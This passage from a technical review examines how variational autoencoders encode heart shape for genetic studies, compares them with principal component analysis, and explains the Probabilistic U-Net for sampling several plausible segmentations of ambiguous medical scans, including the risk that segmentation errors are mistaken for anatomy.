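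They found 49 regions of the genome associated with shape. Twenty had not appeared in earlier studies of the left ventricle or in the team's own analyses of standard measurements and principal components. In a separate group of 5,470 participants, 28 of the 49 associations had a p-value below 0.05, compared with two or three expected by chance, and 47 had an effect in the same direction as in the original group.

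For each of three genes, the researchers examined the latent dimension most strongly associated with it. They averaged the real meshes of people with low, medium and high values of that dimension, and correlated the dimension with standard measurements.

- ***TTN*:** the dimension had a correlation of 0.91 with chamber volume, so it was largely a familiar measurement.
- ***PLN*:** the dimension combined volume (0.72) with roundness (0.53).
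- ***STRN*:** the dimension changed the orientation of the mitral valve, at the ventricle's entrance, without changing the ventricle's size.

Averaging real hearts avoids the unrealistic shapes that a decoder can produce in a latent traversal, but any other property that correlates with the dimension also changes from one average to the next.

The *STRN* association reached the usual threshold in only 15 of the 36 runs. A researcher who trained only one network would probably have missed both the association and the shape factor that led to it.

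### Comparison with principal components

The older way to summarise shapes is principal component analysis (PCA) of the mesh coordinates. It describes each heart as

shape = average shape + b₁v₁ + b₂v₂ + …

where each *v* is a fixed pattern of movement for all the points, and each *b* is a number for that heart. The first pattern accounts for the most variation between hearts, and each later one for less. Increasing *b* moves every point along a straight line.

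A PCA component moves each point in a straight line, which fits some changes in shape poorly. Suppose the rim of the ventricle's base is 20 mm from its centre and the base tilts by 30°. A point on the rim should move along an arc of about 10.5 mm. If it moves the same distance in a straight line at right angles to its radius, it ends up 22.6 mm from the centre, so the base becomes 13% wider as well as tilted. PCA needs further components to correct this, while a VAE's decoder can represent the whole tilt with one dimension. The error is only 0.4% for a tilt of 5°, so the VAE's advantage depends on how much hearts vary.

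Beetz and colleagues argue that their VAE gives a more condensed description than PCA, because ten or eleven of its 16 dimensions had similar activity, whereas the first few components in PCA usually account for most of the variation. But activity is the variance of the encoder's means, and the prior pushes this towards 1 for every heavily used dimension. In the linear VAE that Lucas and colleagues analysed, a component whose variance is 100 times the noise variance would have an activity of 0.99, and one whose variance is 10 times the noise variance would have an activity of 0.90, although the first accounts for ten times as much variation in shape. Similar activities therefore don't show that the dimensions matter equally. Beetz and colleagues also did not compare the VAE's reconstruction errors with those of PCA.

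In their genetic analysis, Bonazzola and colleagues found 49 regions with the pooled networks and 18 with 16 principal components, but the pool had 24 times as many dimensions. By their counts, a single network found about 24 of the 49 regions on average, at a looser threshold than the one used for PCA. These results support pooling many networks more clearly than replacing PCA with one VAE.

The VAE's factors also don't seem easier to interpret than the principal components. In the same study, the first three principal components mainly followed volume, conicity and roundness, and the fourth changed the orientation of the mitral valve, like the *STRN* dimension. PCA also gives the same components, apart from their signs, each time it runs on the same data, whereas Beetz and colleagues found that retraining their VAE with the same settings could change even the number of active dimensions.

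The researchers interpreted all these shapes themselves. Biffi's and Beetz's teams included people from clinical departments, but neither study asked independent doctors to name a dimension or predict its effect. Cetin and colleagues state that their model still needs visual evaluation by human experts. Measurements partly make up for the lack of independent review. For example, Biffi and colleagues computed the muscle mass of every decoded heart, which can confirm that the wall thickened.

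### More hearts and more dimensions

Work from 2025 and 2026 extends shape models to more organs, more of the heart and the whole heartbeat. *Construction of an Organ Shape Atlas Using a Hierarchical Mesh Variational Autoencoder* (2025) applies a mesh VAE to organ shapes. *Learning a dynamic four-chamber shape model of the human heart* (2026) uses data from more than 95,000 UK Biobank participants to build a model that turns the moving meshes of all four chambers into 128 numbers. It reports that the model improved disease diagnosis and age prediction over conventional measurements. The review *Transcending the Annotation Bottleneck* (2026) describes a model by Ometto and colleagues with 182 latent traits for the structure and motion of the heart wall.

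These larger codes may be more informative, but they have far more dimensions to interpret. *A latent ODE approach to full-cycle biventricular cardiac motion modeling* (2026) uses a prior that depends on recorded facts about each person, an idea borrowed from the identifiable VAE. This made the similarities between people more reproducible, but the researchers explicitly do not claim that individual coordinates are unique or have a physiological meaning.

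### Several segmentations of one scan

The heart models use one mask per image to encode how people differ, but a VAE can also encode how the possible masks of a single image differ. *A Probabilistic U-Net for Segmentation of Ambiguous Images* (Kohl, Romera-Paredes and colleagues, 2018) presents such a model, designed for scans where experts disagree.

Suppose two of four radiologists outline a lesion and the other two see nothing abnormal. A network that gives every pixel in the area a probability of 0.5 has captured the doubt, but its map matches neither opinion. The Probabilistic U-Net instead draws complete masks, some with a lesion and some without:

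1. A U-Net computes a grid of features from the image.
2. A second network, the prior net, uses the same image to output a mean and a standard deviation for each of six latent dimensions.
3. The program samples six numbers from these distributions and attaches them to the features at every pixel.
4. A few small layers turn the result into a mask. To get another mask, the program draws six new numbers and repeats only this last stage.

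During training, a third network, the posterior net, takes the image and one radiologist's mask as input and outputs a distribution over latent values. The loss penalises differences between that mask and the model's output, as well as the KL divergence between the posterior net's distribution and the prior net's. This is how the prior net learns to predict plausible latent values from the image alone. The retinal system needed five trained segmentation networks to show its uncertainty, whereas a single Probabilistic U-Net can generate any number of masks.

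Kohl and colleagues tested their model on chest CT scans from 1,010 patients, with masks from four radiologists for each scan. To see what the latent space controlled, they trained a version with only two latent dimensions. In one test image, the first dimension roughly followed the size of the lesion, down to no lesion at all, and the second seemed to follow its shape. The masks from the three radiologists who outlined the lesion lay within one standard deviation of the centre, and the empty mask from the one who saw no lesion lay almost four away. Only about one in 3,000 random samples falls that far out, though the region of empty masks may start closer to the centre. These interpretations are the researchers' own and come from a single image.

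To compare the samples with the radiologists' masks, the team used the squared generalized energy distance:

D² = 2E[d(S, Y)] − E[d(S, S′)] − E[d(Y, Y′)]

Here S and S′ are masks from the model, Y and Y′ are masks from the radiologists, and *d* is 1 minus the IoU. In the example of the divided radiologists, a model that always drew the lesion would score 2 × 0.5 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.5. A model that drew it half the time would score 2 × 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

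The Probabilistic U-Net scored 0.811 with one sample per image, 0.388 with four and 0.287 with 16. With four or more samples, it did better than all four alternatives, including a set of separately trained U-Nets. Part of the improvement from adding samples comes from how the score is calculated, since one sample can't show any disagreement. In the same example, even a perfect model would average 0.5 with one sample and 0.03 with 16.

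The model's uncertainty did not always match the radiologists'. When all four radiologists agreed that a lesion was present, the model sometimes produced too many empty masks. The researchers also tried to identify images where the radiologists disagreed about a lesion's presence by counting how many of 16 samples contained one. This method classified 73.6% of images correctly, compared with 69.9% for the separately trained U-Nets.

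Each scan has only four radiologists' masks, so the team also built a test with known probabilities. They randomly renamed five classes in the segmentation maps of street photographs, which gave 32 possible versions of each map with probabilities from 0.5% to 10.9%. The model closely reproduced these frequencies, including the rare ones.

Six numbers shared by every pixel are less suitable for an image with dozens of separate uncertainties. *A Hierarchical Probabilistic U-Net for Modeling Multi-Scale Ambiguities* (2019) addresses this with latent variables at several scales. On images of nerve cells, the hierarchical model's Rand error, which measures disagreement about which pixels belong together, was 0.06, compared with 0.52 for the earlier model.

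### Segmentation errors that look like anatomy

A VAE trained on masks can't separate features of the heart from segmentation errors. Suppose a ventricle is 90 mm long and the scan has one slice every 7 mm. If the segmentation network misses the slice at the tip, the mask is 7 mm too short and has a blunt end. If this happens in a fifth of the scans, the VAE can reduce its reconstruction error by using a latent dimension to encode it. A traversal of that dimension would then show the heart's tip changing smoothly from pointed to blunt, and a person would probably label this an anatomical feature.

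A rare or irregular mistake is less of a problem, because the VAE gains little from encoding it. Beetz and colleagues found that their model often smoothed away such irregularities, but they acknowledge that errors in segmentation and mesh fitting affect their results. The tip and base of the mesh could be inaccurate because they did not use the scan's lengthwise slices. Two of the model's four most active dimensions changed the pointedness of the tip and the tilt of the base. These may well be real differences between patients, but they are where the meshes are least reliable.

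Some details of a mask may not come from the patient. Biffi and colleagues filled in the gaps between thick slices using 20 hand-labelled hearts. The four-chamber model learned to complete its shapes from CT scans of other people, who may differ from the UK Biobank participants.

Repeating a study does not necessarily expose such errors. Bonazzola and colleagues processed their replication group in exactly the same way as the main group, so a systematic segmentation error would appear in both. If the error were more common in larger people, for example, a gene that affects body size could seem to affect heart shape. This explanation is unlikely for genes such as *TTN*, which have known roles in heart muscle, but it is harder to exclude for genes with no known link to the heart.

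A researcher could use the Probabilistic U-Net to sample many plausible masks of each scan, encode them all, and compare how much a latent value varies within one scan with how much it varies between patients. If the total variance is 1 and the variance within a scan is 0.4, then 40% of the variance in that value comes from uncertainty about where to draw the outline. This comparison would miss an error that appears in every sampled mask. Only a better scan or a corrected outline could reveal such an error.
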